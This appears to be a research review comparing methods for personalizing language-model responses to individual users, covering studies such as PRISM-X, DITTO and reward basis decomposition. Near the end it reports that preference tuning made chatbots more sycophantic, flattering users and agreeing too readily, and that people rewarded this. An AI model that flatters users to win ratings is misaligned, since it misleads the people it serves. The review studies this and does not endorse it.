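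In *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task*, Gröner and Chiou (2026) ran a simplified version of PRELUDE with both kinds of user. The users edited summaries of Wikipedia articles for an assigned audience, such as children watching television or busy managers. One assistant had the last five pairs of original and edited summaries in its prompt, another kept a running list of inferred preferences, and a third did not learn from the edits. With GPT-4o as the user, the first two assistants did better than the third after a single edit and then stopped improving.

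With 30 real people, the assistant that used past edits showed no significant improvement over ten summaries. The assistant that kept a list improved, but all eight of its users seemed to be only deleting sentences. It was also slow to load, which may have driven away the more careful participants. Gröner and Chiou conclude that neither method gave people a reliable benefit. Each assistant had only 8 to 13 users, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate benefit.

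The simulated user was easier to learn from because its edits were more extreme and more consistent. Its summaries for children used simpler language and averaged 157 tokens, compared with 88 for people's summaries. People often just cut text, and the instructions had told them not to spend too long on each summary. The amount of editing is therefore hard to interpret, since an unedited summary may mean that the user was satisfied or tired. Gröner and Chiou excluded 16 people who left the first summary unchanged, assuming that they weren't taking the task seriously. The edits also didn't measure personal taste, because the researchers had assigned the audiences.

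One study did ask people to judge text written for them. *Aligning Language Models with Demonstrated Feedback* (Shaikh, Lam and colleagues, 2024) introduced DITTO, which fine-tunes a language model on a few of a person's texts and has the model write its own versions. DITTO then trains the model to prefer the person's texts to the model's versions, and its later versions to its earlier ones. This turns a handful of samples into many preference pairs.

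Sixteen people, many of them PhD students, each supplied four sample emails. They then compared emails for two new tasks without knowing which method had produced each one.

| Method | Information about the person | Share of comparisons won |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | None | 27.3% |
| GPT-4 | Instructions the person wrote and refined | 46.9% |
| GPT-4 | Four samples in the prompt | 51.6% |
| Small model, ordinary fine-tuning | Four samples | 55.5% |
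| Small model, DITTO | Four samples | 68.8% |

Each method took part in 128 comparisons, so each percentage has a standard error of about four points. DITTO's lead is clear, but GPT-4 did about equally well whether prompted with people's own instructions or with their writing samples.

These results don't show how much of the improvement was individual, because nobody judged emails from a model trained on another participant's samples. Compared with DITTO, GPT-4 overused stock phrases such as "hope this message finds you well", and almost any PhD student's emails might have taught a model to avoid them. The participants also saw GPT-4's drafts while preparing their samples and could edit them instead of starting from scratch. A follow-up could repeat the test with the samples swapped between participants.

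Shaikh and colleagues also roughly compared writing samples with judgments. One of them judged 500 pairs of drafts, and a model trained on those choices did worse than DITTO did with four of that person's emails. A language model wrote both drafts in each pair, so the person could only pick the one closer to their own writing. A few samples may therefore be more useful than hundreds of judgments for writing in someone's name, but four emails could be of very little use for choosing what that person would like to read.

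### Asking people what they want

People answering a questionnaire may not know what drives their choices. *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance* (Lai, Buçinca and colleagues, 2026) studied when people want help with an email. The researchers created 16 scenarios by combining two levels each of urgency, effort, sender importance and email type. Fifty people who regularly handle email at work each saw 15 pairs of scenarios and, for each pair, chose the one in which they would rather have AI draft the reply. They then ranked the four factors by importance.

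Effort had the strongest relationship with people's choices, with a correlation of 0.60 across the scenarios, while urgency had a correlation of about zero. People ranked urgency first, but its average rank of 2.06 was close to effort's 2.18. Lai and colleagues call this a complete inversion, which is too strong because people overrated urgency but still recognized that effort mattered.

The researchers then predicted the 750 choices using different weights on the four factors. Weights based on people's rankings predicted 57.7% of the choices correctly, equal weights 58.9%, and weights based on actual choices 61.3%. The ranking-based weights got about nine more choices wrong than equal weights did, which could be due to chance. The difference in accuracy between the ranking-based and choice-based weights was statistically significant.

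Each set of weights applied to everyone, so the study compares population models and doesn't show whether a woman's own ranking predicts her choices better than somebody else's would. Urgency could have a weight of zero because some people wanted help with urgent emails and others preferred to handle those alone, in which case everyone who ranked urgency first could be right that it mattered to them. The study is also about when people want help, and their reports about which texts they like could be more or less accurate.

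Chen and colleagues tested stated preferences about the responses themselves. Before using the chatbots in PRISM, participants had rated how important seven attributes, such as creativity and factual accuracy, were to them. The researchers analyzed 1,396 people's ratings of 29,347 responses from 21 language models. They compared each person's ratings of responses to the same prompt to see which features went with higher ratings.

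They first measured each attribute with a simple feature of the text, such as variety of vocabulary for creativity. People who said an attribute was important gave its feature hardly any more weight than others did, with an average difference of 0.09 points on a 100-point scale (standard error 0.08). Matching participants with their own questionnaires did not give significantly better results than shuffling the questionnaires among them.

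The result changed when Chen and colleagues measured the attributes by how other participants perceived each language model. People who valued creativity, for instance, tended to give higher ratings to models that others found creative, and the average difference across attributes rose to 0.93 points. So the questionnaires contained information about individuals that the simple text features did not capture. A developer who asks people how much they value creativity still has to work out which texts they will find creative.

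Specific requests were easier to use for predicting preferences. Longer responses generally received higher ratings. But people who had asked for shorter answers in other conversations gave length less weight, and those who had asked for longer answers gave it more. This was true even when the researchers counted only requests from earlier conversations.

Chen and colleagues then tried to predict which of two responses a person would rate higher. A population model was right 65.8% of the time. The table shows how several additions changed that accuracy.

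| Addition to the population model | Change in accuracy (percentage points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Stated priorities, with text features | −0.23 | −0.45 to 0.00 |
| Stated priorities, with others' perceptions of each model | +0.02 | −0.11 to 0.17 |
| Requests about length and other comments in other conversations | +0.13 | 0.02 to 0.24 |
| A more flexible population model, with no personal information | +1.11 | 0.73 to 1.52 |

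Stated priorities therefore did not detectably help predict choices, much as Chung and colleagues found them of limited use in LiteraryTaste. In PRISM-X, Kirk and colleagues instead put stated wishes in the model's prompt. The gain from comments is tiny and might not remain statistically significant after a correction for the dozen comparisons Chen and colleagues made.

But observing people's ratings worked no better than asking them. Using weights learned from a person's ratings in other conversations lowered accuracy by 0.02 points. Most people had only about six conversations, too few to estimate their individual weights. When the researchers estimated each person's weights separately from two random halves of their conversations, the two estimates correlated at only 0.02. The experiment therefore can't show that questionnaires are worse than a long record of choices.

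People differed consistently in how much they valued length. The average weight was 0.23, with a standard deviation of 0.17 between people. If these weights are normally distributed, about 9% of people prefer the shorter of two otherwise equal responses. An accurate answer about length would change the prediction only for those people.

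## Fitting a personal model and comparing it with a population model

Chen and colleagues had too little data from each person to estimate individual tastes. To get more out of such small samples, developers can describe everybody's taste with the same short list of features, which leaves only a few weights to estimate for each person. They can also assume that a person resembles the population until her choices show otherwise.

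### A shared part and a personal part

A reward model turns each text into an embedding of several thousand numbers. One person's choices are too few to estimate a weight for each number. Low-rank methods therefore use everyone's choices to find a handful of directions in the embedding space, each of which gives every text a score. One direction might run from cold to warm, though most have no obvious name. Fitting a personal model then requires estimating only one weight per direction.

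Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, split each of these weights into a population part and a personal part. User $u$'s reward for text $x$ is

$$r_u(x) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} (\bar w_k + \delta_{uk})\, s_k(x)$$

Here $s_k(x)$ is the text's score on direction $k$, $\bar w_k$ is the population's weight on that direction, and $\delta_{uk}$ is how much the user's weight differs from it. A program searches for the directions and weights that make the recorded choices most probable under the Bradley–Terry formula. Setting every $\delta$ to zero gives a population model fitted to the same data.

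In the earlier example, one reader weights brevity at 2 and warmth at 1, and the other does the opposite. The population weights are both 1.5, so the first reader's personal terms are +0.5 for brevity and −0.5 for warmth. When the choice is between the short, cold letter and the long, warm one, the population model gives each a 50% chance of being chosen. The first reader's own model scores the short letter one point higher, which gives it a 73% chance.

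LoRe, an earlier method that Eldagla and colleagues built on, doesn't allow negative weights and requires each user's weights to add up to 1. With only one direction, every user has a weight of 1, so the model gives everyone the same taste. LoRe can represent opposite tastes only by learning a second direction opposite to the first. Eldagla and colleagues allow negative weights, so one direction can represent both a reader who loves ornament and a reader who hates it.

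### Shrinking toward the population

Suppose readers in general give warmth a weight of 0.4, and individual readers' weights vary around this with a standard deviation of 0.3. One woman's first 20 choices suggest a weight of −0.4, as if she disliked warmth. She may really dislike it, or 20 choices may have given a misleading picture. The standard solution is to take a weighted average of her own estimate and the population's:

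$$\hat w = \omega\, w_{\text{own}} + (1-\omega)\,\bar w, \qquad \omega = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + V}$$

In this formula $\tau^2$ is the variance of the true weights between readers, here 0.09, and $V$ is the variance of the error in her own estimate. If the texts in a pair typically differ by about one unit of warmth, $V$ is roughly 4 divided by the number of choices. With 20 choices, $V$ is 0.2, $\omega$ is 0.31 and the combined estimate is +0.15. This is still positive, so her model makes the same predictions as the population model for texts that differ only in warmth. If her own estimate were still −0.4 after 200 choices, the combined estimate would be −0.25 and those predictions would reverse. The combined estimate changes sign at about 44 choices.

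Statisticians call this shrinkage. Eldagla and colleagues get much the same effect by penalizing large personal terms during fitting, so that a term stays near zero unless the data strongly support a larger value.

*PEBS* applies shrinkage to how people use a rating scale. It starts with a pooled reward model's scores and fits two numbers for each rater: an offset that moves all the predicted ratings up or down, and a slope that spreads them out or squeezes them together. For 1,394 people in PRISM, this reduced the typical error on the 100-point scale from 25.5 to 23.3 points. Fitting each rater separately without shrinkage reduced it to 23.7, but needed about 20 ratings per person to match the pooled model. Shrinkage did better than the pooled model from five ratings per person onward. With about three it did worse, which should not happen on average when the variances are known exactly,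 so the method probably estimated them badly.

The correction did not help predict which of two responses a person would prefer. Accuracy on pairs was 68.3% with or without it, because a rater's offset cancels between two responses and a positive slope never changes their order. Only one of the 1,394 raters had a negative slope, which would mean preferring the responses that the pooled model scores lowest. Offsets alone reduced the error by 7.5%, compared with 8.6% for the full method, so most of the improvement came from learning how generous each rater was.

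### Four models on the same choices

To find out how much of a personal model's accuracy comes from knowing the person, researchers have to test it alongside other models on choices that none of them has seen. Suppose they get these results:

| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Off-the-shelf reward model | 64% |
| Pooled model, fitted to everyone in the dataset | 67% |
| Another person's model | 65% |
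| The person's own model | 68% |

The personalization gain is one point. Comparing the personal model only with the off-the-shelf model would give four points, but three of them come from fitting the dataset's particular prompts, responses and instructions. Comparing it with another person's model gives three points. That shows the model has learned something individual, but it overstates the benefit, because the other person's model contains tastes that this reader doesn't share and errors from a small sample.

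### Results on Community Alignment and PRISM

Eldagla and colleagues made these comparisons on PRISM and on Community Alignment, a collection of preferences from 15,000 people in five countries. They took 200 people from Community Alignment who had each judged at least 50 pairs of English responses, with a median of 225. They fitted the models to three fifths of the conversation turns, used another fifth to choose settings, and tested them on the last fifth.

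The off-the-shelf reward model predicted 64.0% of the test choices. The full model, with personal terms, did 3.0 points better, but all of the improvement came from the population part. The personal terms changed accuracy by −0.07 points, with a standard deviation of 0.19 across repeated fits.

Varying the strength of the penalty, which might have held the personal terms too close to zero to be useful, made no detectable difference. Neither did removing it altogether, or limiting the test to the 141 people with at least 200 pairs or the 37 with at least 250.

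They then tried to adapt the model to 60 people whose choices it had never seen. The population part alone was right 66.6% of the time for these people, so what it had learned was not peculiar to the people it was fitted to. Learning personal terms from their own choices did not help:

| Pairs from the new person | Accuracy with personal terms | Change from population part alone |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 65.4% | −1.2 points |
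| 10 | 65.5% | −1.1 points |
| 25 | 66.3% | −0.3 points |
| 50 | 66.1% | −0.5 points |

The results for PRISM were similar, though each of its 1,029 people had supplied far less data. In one run, the population part raised accuracy from 59.0% to 63.3%, but a person's own direction predicted their choices no better than that of another person chosen at random.

"Population" here means the people and prompts in one dataset. When Eldagla and colleagues randomly split 941 Community Alignment users into two halves, a population model fitted to one half predicted the other half's choices almost as well as a model fitted to that other half (67.0% against 67.2%). But the population model from PRISM correctly predicted only 59.8% of pairs in Community Alignment, worse than the off-the-shelf model. The difference could come from the people, the prompts or the chatbots that wrote the responses.

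### Checking that the method can find personal taste

A result of zero could also mean that the method can't detect personal taste. Eldagla and colleagues therefore invented 60 users with known tastes. Each user liked some of ten qualities, such as confidence or formatting, and disliked others. They all judged responses from the same pool, and at least two users disagreed about which response was better in 37% of the response pairs. In one test, a single direction fitted to everyone predicted 52% of the choices, while each user's own direction predicted 91%. Averaged over four tests, a user's own direction was 40 percentage points more accurate than another user's.

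The researchers also added artificial preferences to the real PRISM data. They removed users' existing preferences along one direction of the embedding, then made half the users favor one end and half the other. With 15 pairs per user, the personal model reached 88% accuracy and the pooled model 57%. So PRISM contains enough data to reveal a strong, simple difference between people.

These experiments also show why negative weights matter. With one direction, LoRe predicted 51% of the invented users' choices, about the same as chance, while Reward Basis Decomposition predicted 89%. LoRe needed two directions to match that accuracy.

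### An error in LoRe's earlier results

LoRe had earlier appeared to predict individual choices far better than this. Eldagla and colleagues traced its published figures to a formatting error in its released code, and report that LoRe's creators confirmed the problem in private correspondence. The code stored each chosen response as ordinary text but each rejected response as a Python list, with brackets and quotation marks. A model could identify the rejected response by this punctuation. The test data had the same flaw, so testing on unseen choices didn't expose it. When Eldagla and colleagues formatted both responses the same way, accuracy fell from about 98% to about 59%, no better than the off-the-shelf model.

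An accuracy of 98% should have raised suspicion anyway, because when people are asked to make the same choices again, they change their answers too often for any model to predict them that well.

On the corrected Community Alignment data, LoRe memorized its training choices, predicting 99.5% of them correctly but only 61% of new ones, three percentage points below the off-the-shelf model. With a single direction, which limited how much it could memorize, LoRe almost matched the off-the-shelf model.

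### What the zero leaves open

The planted preferences were much stronger than most real ones are likely to be. Suppose one reader in ten reverses the general preference on a fifth of all pairs, and everyone chooses the option they prefer 80% of the time. On those pairs, a perfect personal model would predict these readers' choices correctly 80% of the time and the population model 20%. Over all pairs, the personal model would be 12 points more accurate for each of these readers, but only 1.2 points more accurate on average over everyone. A model that learned a quarter of the difference would gain 0.3 points on average, which would be hard to distinguish from the variation between fits. Eldagla and colleagues accept that their experiments don't rule out weaker tastes, or tastes that take another form.

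The invented users all judged the same responses, whereas people in PRISM wrote their own prompts. One person's training pairs might be about recipes and politics, and her test pairs about a quarrel with her sister. If she likes blunt recipes and gentle advice, a single set of weights will describe neither preference. Different prompts also make it harder to tell whether two people have different tastes or just asked different questions.

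The embedding may also lack information about the qualities on which readers differ. It comes from a reward model trained to produce one score for everyone, so training may have preserved what matters to the average reader and discarded the rest. If half of readers love semicolons and the other half hate them, semicolons have no effect on the pooled score, and training would do little to preserve information about them. The planted preferences could not reveal this problem, because the researchers planted them in the embedding itself.

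Length is a better test, since an embedding is likely to reflect it. In Community Alignment, always predicting that the person would prefer the response with more words would have been right 50.8% of the time. Either few people cared about length, or some wanted long answers and others wanted short ones, and their preferences canceled out. Personal terms should have improved predictions in the second case, so the first is more likely. Chen and colleagues found that people in PRISM differed in how much they valued length, but most leaned the same way.

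The simplest form of the model, with one direction, can also reverse a person's entire taste, but it did so in only 13 of 1,000 fits. Like the single negative slope in *PEBS*, this suggests that very few people prefer the opposite of what others like on every quality, though many could still do so on one. The null result also concerns chatbot responses, which people may choose for their information more than their prose. The literary passages in LiteraryTaste gave more reason to think that a reader's own choices are worth learning from.

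### Studies that report gains

*Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (Lee, Kweon and colleagues, 2026) reports a small gain on PRISM. Its method, VRF, also gives each person weights on shared directions, but represents a person as a range of possible tastes instead of a single estimate. The range is wide for someone who has made few or inconsistent choices. The table compares VRF with three earlier personal methods and a pooled model, all trained from the same small language model.

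| Model | Simulated users | Summaries | PRISM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model, no preference training | 58.8% | 51.8% | 54.8% |
| Pooled | 90.4% | 60.9% | 60.1% |
| VPL | 86.6% | 57.7% | 59.2% |
| PAL | 89.0% | 61.2% | 60.8% |
| LoRe | 89.0% | 61.7% | 60.0% |
| VRF | 95.3% | 62.9% | 61.8% |

On PRISM, VRF was 7.0 points more accurate than the starting model, but the pooled model was already 5.3 points more accurate. The remaining 1.7 points may not all come from personalization, because VRF also uses a different training formula, which gives less weight to pairs on which the shared directions disagree. Without that formula, VRF's accuracy on PRISM fell to 58.2%, below that of the pooled model, which used the ordinary one. For new users, VRF's lead over PAL was largest with only one choice from each user. A single choice reveals very little about a person's taste, so some of that lead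 probably comes from better use of what people have in common. Testing VRF with another person's choices would show how much of its gain depends on the individual.

The quality of the population model also matters. The population part of Eldagla and colleagues' model, which used a larger underlying model, reached 63.3% on PRISM, while VRF reached 61.8% even with personal information. The two studies divided the data differently, so the figures aren't strictly comparable. Still, Chen and colleagues also gained more from a better population model than from any information about the individual.

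*PERSONAJUDGE* (He, Qi and colleagues, 2026) did test with other people's data. Trained annotators compared pairs of chatbot responses for helpfulness or harmlessness, and could also answer "neutral". For each task, 21 annotators judged 100 pairs each. A language model then predicted an annotator's answers from one to eight of that annotator's earlier judgments.

| Examples in the prompt | Harmlessness | Helpfulness |
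|---|---|---|
| None | 45.2% | 49.6% |
| Another annotator's | 45.0% | 47.1% |
| The annotator's own | 47.7% | 51.5% |

The first row covers all the test items, and the other two cover the 84% that at least two annotators had judged. The model predicted an annotator's judgments better from their own examples than from another annotator's, by 2.8 points for harmlessness and 4.4 for helpfulness, so it learned something about individuals. For helpfulness, though, more than half of that difference arose because another annotator's examples made the predictions worse than no examples at all. Across all the test items, an annotator's own examples improved predictions by 2.8 points for harmlessness and 1.4 for helpfulness, compared with no examples.

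Some examples also came with the annotator's spoken explanation of the choice, recorded while watching a replay of the session. Compared with using answers alone, including these explanations raised accuracy from 48.9% to 50.5% for harmlessness and from 50.1% to 53.7% for helpfulness. Records of clicks and reading times lowered accuracy. A few explained choices may be as useful as many unexplained ones, because an explanation can reveal which quality led to the choice, which the choice alone can't show.

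Even so, the model was not significantly better than a rule that always predicts the annotator's most frequent answer. Among the ten annotators who did both tasks, the rate of "neutral" answers in one task correlated at 0.73 with the rate in the other. A predictor can therefore do fairly well by learning an answering habit that has little to do with the texts. Comparing the model with this rule is slightly unfair to the model, because He and colleagues tried to show it equal numbers of neutral and other answers, which hid how often the annotator chose "neutral". Combining that frequency with the answers shown to the model might work better than using either alone.

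He and colleagues see stronger evidence in the roughly one-fifth of items where an annotator disagreed with the majority. The model gave the annotator's exact answer on 36% to 37% of these, while always predicting the majority answer would get none right. But guessing at random among three answers would be right 33% of the time.

### Whose judgments are easiest to predict

Personal models make the smallest errors for people who agree with everyone else. *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?* (Lowmanstone, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 methods of predicting individuals' ratings on 46 datasets. People had rated texts for qualities such as politeness or hatefulness, not for how much they liked them. When a rater's disagreement with others was one standard deviation above average, the squared error of the predictions was higher by 2.5% of the square of the scale's range. On a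 100-point scale, that would raise a typical error of 25 points to about 30.

He and colleagues found the same pattern in their annotators, and it has at least two possible explanations. Dissenters may have unusual tastes that the models can't learn, or they may answer carelessly, which would make them both disagree with others and hard to predict. Neither study had people judge the same items twice, so neither can distinguish between these explanations.

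Personalization can also help a person whose choices remain hard to predict. Suppose that switching from a population model to a personal one raises the share of choices predicted correctly from 75% to 76% for a conventional reader and from 50% to 60% for a dissenter. The dissenter is still harder to predict but gains ten times as much. If most readers are conventional, the average gain would make personal models look barely worthwhile. Shrinkage can make predictions worse for a dissenter who has supplied little data, because it pulls her estimate toward people she doesn't resemble. In *PEBS*, shrinkage helped 72% of raters and hurt 28%.

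Lowmanstone and colleagues expected predictions to be better for people who had supplied more ratings but found no significant relationship. However, this compares different people, and someone who rates a thousand texts may differ from someone who rates ten in patience, care or opinions. Collecting more ratings from the same person could still improve predictions for that person. *PEBS* varied the number of ratings used from each rater and found that its advantage over the pooled model never shrank as the number grew.

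### Invented tastes and benchmark scores

Simulated users usually make personalization look more valuable than it is for real people. For their 60 simulated users, for example, Eldagla and colleagues rejected any candidate whose tastes were too similar to another's, left out pairs on which a user had no clear preference, and built every taste from directions in the embedding that the model would use. These choices are sensible for checking whether a method works at all, but each makes the tastes easier to learn.

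The invented users also never contradicted themselves. If they had chosen their favorite only 80% of the time, the gap between their personal models and the pooled model in the test above would have shrunk from 39 points to 23, even if the models had learned their tastes just as well. In general, if people choose their favorite with probability $q$, the gap is multiplied by $2q - 1$.

Researchers who simulate users choose how much those users differ, and that choice largely determines how much a personal model gains over a pooled one. The simulated users in Lee and colleagues' experiments come from PersonalLLM, a benchmark with a setting for how diverse their preferences are, and nobody knows which setting best matches real people. VRF beat the pooled model by 4.9 points with very diverse users, 4.0 with moderately diverse users and 1.9 with nearly uniform ones.

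A benchmark can also pair real people's needs with generated answers. *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) uses 2,830 questions, each from a different person, with criteria describing what that person wanted from an answer. For each question, a language model wrote one answer to meet the criteria and another to avoid meeting them. The benchmark tests whether a reward model scores the first answer higher.

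| Judge | Arts | Lifestyle | Society |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best model, told nothing about the person | 72.4% | 75.9% | 75.5% |
| Simple classifier using only function words | 65.0% | 64.5% | 61.4% |
| Same best model, given the person's criteria | 97.8% | 99.1% | 98.6% |

Reward models thus picked the preferred answer in up to three quarters of the pairs without knowing whom the answers were for. Ma and colleagues explain that personal criteria overlap with what most people want. In one case, someone with a problem at work wanted advice about communicating with a supervisor. The rejected answer discussed narrow technical matters instead, so almost any reader might have preferred the other one.

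The rejected answers were also somewhat worse in general quality. Human annotators rated their helpfulness 4.3 to 4.6 out of 5, compared with 4.9 to 5.0 for the chosen answers. A small difference is enough for a reward model to pick the better answer most of the time, although Ma and colleagues describe the two as equivalent in general quality. The function-word classifier shows that the answers also differed in style, but the reward models probably did not rely on this, since rewording the answers hardly changed the models' accuracy.

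The remaining gap of more than 20 points doesn't measure how often a person would reject what most people prefer, because no one in the test chose between two answers to their own question. Ma and colleagues attribute the gap to genuinely personal preferences, but the top score comes from a model that was given the criteria used to write the answers. That score shows that the model can recognize an answer written to meet those criteria. When the researchers gave reward models the person's past questions instead of the criteria, accuracy generally fell. When a separate model first turned those questions into a list of likely criteria, accuracy recovered and often exceeded the original score.

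*Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* compared real conversations with simulated ones. Language models read people's chat histories and listed facts about them, such as a preference for bullet points. The share of facts that annotators judged doubtful or wrong was 22 percentage points higher for real conversations than for simulated ones. Often the model had treated one request as a lasting trait, for example by inferring from a single translation that someone was learning French. Language models also marked 40% to 60% of the facts as relevant to a new request, while each annotator marked about 20%.

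*Re-Centering Humans* then gave models only the facts that most annotators had considered relevant, but annotators still rated 54.6% of the personalized responses no better than generic ones. Language models acting as judges gave higher ratings than people did, and several rated responses higher for openly mentioning a fact about the user, which made almost no difference to the annotators. A benchmark with simulated users and an automatic judge could therefore show a gain that people would not notice. However, the annotators were not the people whose conversations the models had read, and those people might have liked the personalized responses more.

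## Testing personalized models on the people they were built for

Most studies of personal models test how well they predict choices that people have already made. A more direct test is to build a model from one person's ratings, have it write for that person, and ask them to compare its writing with a pooled model's without knowing which is which. Kirk and colleagues ran this test in their PRISM-X experiment.

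### Four chatbots compared blind

The 530 PRISM participants who returned in September 2025 each talked to four models:

- The base model was Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, with no further training.
- The pooled model was the same model after training on everyone's PRISM ratings together.
- The personal model learned from the same ratings, but also learned a vector for each person, a list of numbers that it receives before the conversation as if it were ten extra tokens. Each vector is a mix of ten components that all participants share, so a person's ratings only have to determine ten weights.
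- The prompted model had no PRISM training and received a description of the person instead. Some descriptions gave only demographic facts, while others added the person's stated wishes and a profile that GPT-4o had written from their earlier conversations. Half of these models were the 8B version of Llama and half were a 70B version.

Participants completed four rounds, one each on a topic of their choice, their values, a controversial subject and their emotional wellbeing. In each round, they wrote an opening message, saw the four models' responses side by side and chose a favorite. They then talked to all four models for at least two minutes, ranked them, rated each conversation from 0 to 100, and said how much they would pay for a weekly subscription.

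| Model | Chosen as best first response | Rating, compared with base | Weekly price, compared with base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.8% | +5.78 | +$0.43 |
| Pooled | 28.5% | +4.33 | +$0.33 |
| Base | 22.0% | 0 | 0 |
| Prompted | 17.7% | −3.61 | −$0.22 |

On the ratings, pooled tuning accounted for 4.33 of the 5.78 points the personal model gained over the base model, or about three quarters. Personalization accounted for the remaining 1.5 points, with a 95% interval of about 0.1 to 2.8, so its share of the total gain could be anywhere from 2% to nearly half.

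Server failures also make the three-quarters estimate uncertain. A model failed to respond at some point in about 7% of conversations, and the pooled model failed most often. A failure on the first turn lowered a model's rating by about 56 points. The ratings in the table include a statistical adjustment for these failures, but leaving out the affected conversations instead raises the pooled share of the gain to 86%. Leaving out every participant who saw a failure raises it to 93% and shrinks the personalization gain to 0.4 points.

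People also ranked the two tuned models about equally. In rounds without failures, they ranked the personal model above the base model 59% of the time and the pooled model above the base model 58%. They ranked the personal model above the pooled model 51% of the time, with a 95% interval of 49% to 53%. The personal model did somewhat better on first responses, where pooled tuning accounts for only about two thirds of its gain over the base model.

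As in the tests on recorded choices, a small average gain could hide large gains for a few people. The experiment couldn't identify any such people because each participant rated each model only four times, which leaves a standard error of about 15 points on the difference between one person's average ratings of two models.

The experiment also doesn't show that the 1.5 points came from fitting the model to the individual. The personal model's training differed from the pooled model's in other ways too, and no participant talked to a model that used another participant's vector. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026) includes such a control in a trial of charity appeals, where participants see personalized, falsely personalized and generic posts and make real donations.

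*Not Your Diary, Just Your Topic* (Romanova, Kiselev and colleagues, 2026) measured how much it matters which other user's history is used for comparison in a news categorization task. A user's own history gave better predictions than a random user's, but the category labels in the history accounted for 86% of that gap. For users who weren't in the training data, their own history was only 0.65 points better than a similar user's, a difference that could be due to chance.

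### Longer and friendlier answers

All four models had instructions to answer in about 50 words. The tuned models' first responses averaged 355 characters, compared with 306 for the base model and 262 for the prompted model. An extra 100 characters raised the odds that a participant would choose a response by 57%. The next table shows how much of each model's advantage or disadvantage remained after Kirk and colleagues controlled for length. In the first two rows, 1 means the model did as well as the base model.

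| Measure | Personal | Pooled | Prompted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Odds of being the favorite first response | 1.46 → 1.14 | 1.31 → 1.02 | 0.80 → 0.98 |
| Odds of ranking first after the conversation | 1.70 → 1.19 | 1.60 → 1.19 | 0.80 → 1.00 |
| Rating, compared with base | 5.78 → 3.26 | 4.33 → 2.54 | −3.61 → −1.96 |

After controlling for length, the personal model keeps an advantage over the base model on every measure, and Kirk and colleagues take this as a sign that individual personalization has benefits beyond length. But the pooled model, which isn't personalized, also keeps an advantage over the base model in rankings and ratings. The personal model's lead over the pooled model falls from 1.5 to 0.7 rating points, which is probably too small to distinguish from zero, and it disappears in the rankings. Its lead on first responses is unchanged, which is the best evidence in the experiment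 for a personalization gain, though that lead was only borderline significant even before the control for length.

Controlling for length may remove too much of people's real preference. People may have talked longer to the models they liked, so their preference may have caused some of the extra length. Wanting fuller answers is also a real preference, and ten more words can add a useful detail to a 50-word answer.

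Kirk and colleagues also had GPT-5.4 score the conversations from 1 to 10 on several traits. Tuning made the models more sycophantic, meaning that they flattered people and agreed with them too readily. It also made them more inclined to act like a friend, and more specific. Multiplying each change by its relationship with the ratings gives a rough idea of how much it mattered:

| Trait | Change with tuning | Rating points per unit | Product |
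|---|---|---|---|
| Specificity | +0.46 | 4.88 | 2.2 |
| Length of the whole conversation | +297 characters | 0.64 per 100 characters | 1.9 |
| Sycophancy | +0.50 | 2.25 | 1.1 |
| Acting like a friend | +0.63 | 1.11 | 0.7 |

The products add up to about 6 points. On average, people rated the two tuned models 6.9 points higher than the other two, so four traits that people in general reward could explain most of the difference. These are correlations, and some may have other causes. But the personal model scored highest of the four models on sycophancy, friendliness and specificity, so even its small lead over the pooled model may partly come from qualities that most people like. People also gave their ratings after conversations of a few minutes, and they might tire of a flattering assistant after a few months.

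Participants were poor at judging which model had information about their preferences. When they rated how likely each model was to have this information, the pooled model scored 9.4 points higher than the prompted model, which had been given a description of them. In 79.4% of rounds, the first response that felt most personalized was also the participant's favorite. People may assume that an answer they like was personalized for them.

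### Reasons the gain might be larger elsewhere

The pooled model may already personalize somewhat. If people who ask about scripture tend to want a different kind of answer from people who ask about cryptocurrency, a pooled model can learn this from the questions alone. Kirk and colleagues raise this possibility. If it is true, the three quarters includes some personal taste.

The personal model also had little data to learn from. PRISM contains about 46 ratings per person, all for chatbots from 2023. Most participants said their general wishes hadn't changed, but their reactions to particular answers may have. If individual tastes drift in different directions while the average stays the same, old data will harm a personal model more than a pooled one. A larger set of recent ratings might therefore give a larger gain.

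The base model's small size could have affected the results. A weak model has many faults that annoy everyone, so pooled tuning has a lot to fix. Today's leading models have already had extensive tuning of this kind, so personal taste might make up a larger share of the remaining improvement. A stronger model might also make better use of a description of the user. In this experiment, though, people rated the 70B prompted model about 6 points lower than the 8B version. In *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization*, the personalized responses of GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were only slightly better than generic ones, and personalization made some open models' responses worse.

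Giving a model a description of the user may make people like its answers less because the answers get shorter. In *UXBench Pro* (2026), most assistants wrote shorter responses when they had a user profile, and those that shortened their responses most also had the largest drops in preference (a correlation of 0.96). Even evaluators who could see the true profile preferred the response written without it 54.8% of the time. In PRISM-X, controlling for length removed nearly all of the prompted model's disadvantage in choices and rankings. The poor result for prompting is therefore weak evidence against telling a model about its user.

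Like the tests on recorded choices, the experiment also used conversation instead of prose, and 50 words leave little room for style.

### Simulated users in the same experiment

Kirk and colleagues repeated the experiment with GPT-4o playing each participant, based on that person's demographics, stated wishes and description of their values. In one version, GPT-4o read the person's four conversations and ranked the models. In another, it held its own conversations with the models before ranking them. The comparison uses Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and averages 0 for random ones.

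| Source of the ranking | Matches the person's top-ranked model | Kendall's tau |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 25% | 0 |
| GPT-4o, after its own conversations | 32.3% | 0.11 |
| GPT-4o, after reading the person's conversations | 40.1% | 0.22 |
| The person's own ratings in the same round | 68.8% | 0.57 |

Always naming the personal model would have been right about a third of the time, so GPT-4o's own conversations seem to have given it almost no information about individual favorites. The people's figures are hard to match because they rated the conversations just after ranking them, but GPT-4o scored far lower even when it read the same conversations.

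The simulated users did much better on averages. Estimates of the four models' overall appeal correlated at 0.98 to 0.99 between simulated and real users, but a high correlation is easy to get when two models are clearly better than the other two. When GPT-4o read the real conversations, it ranked the pooled model above the personal one, so anyone relying on those rankings would have concluded that personalization does harm.

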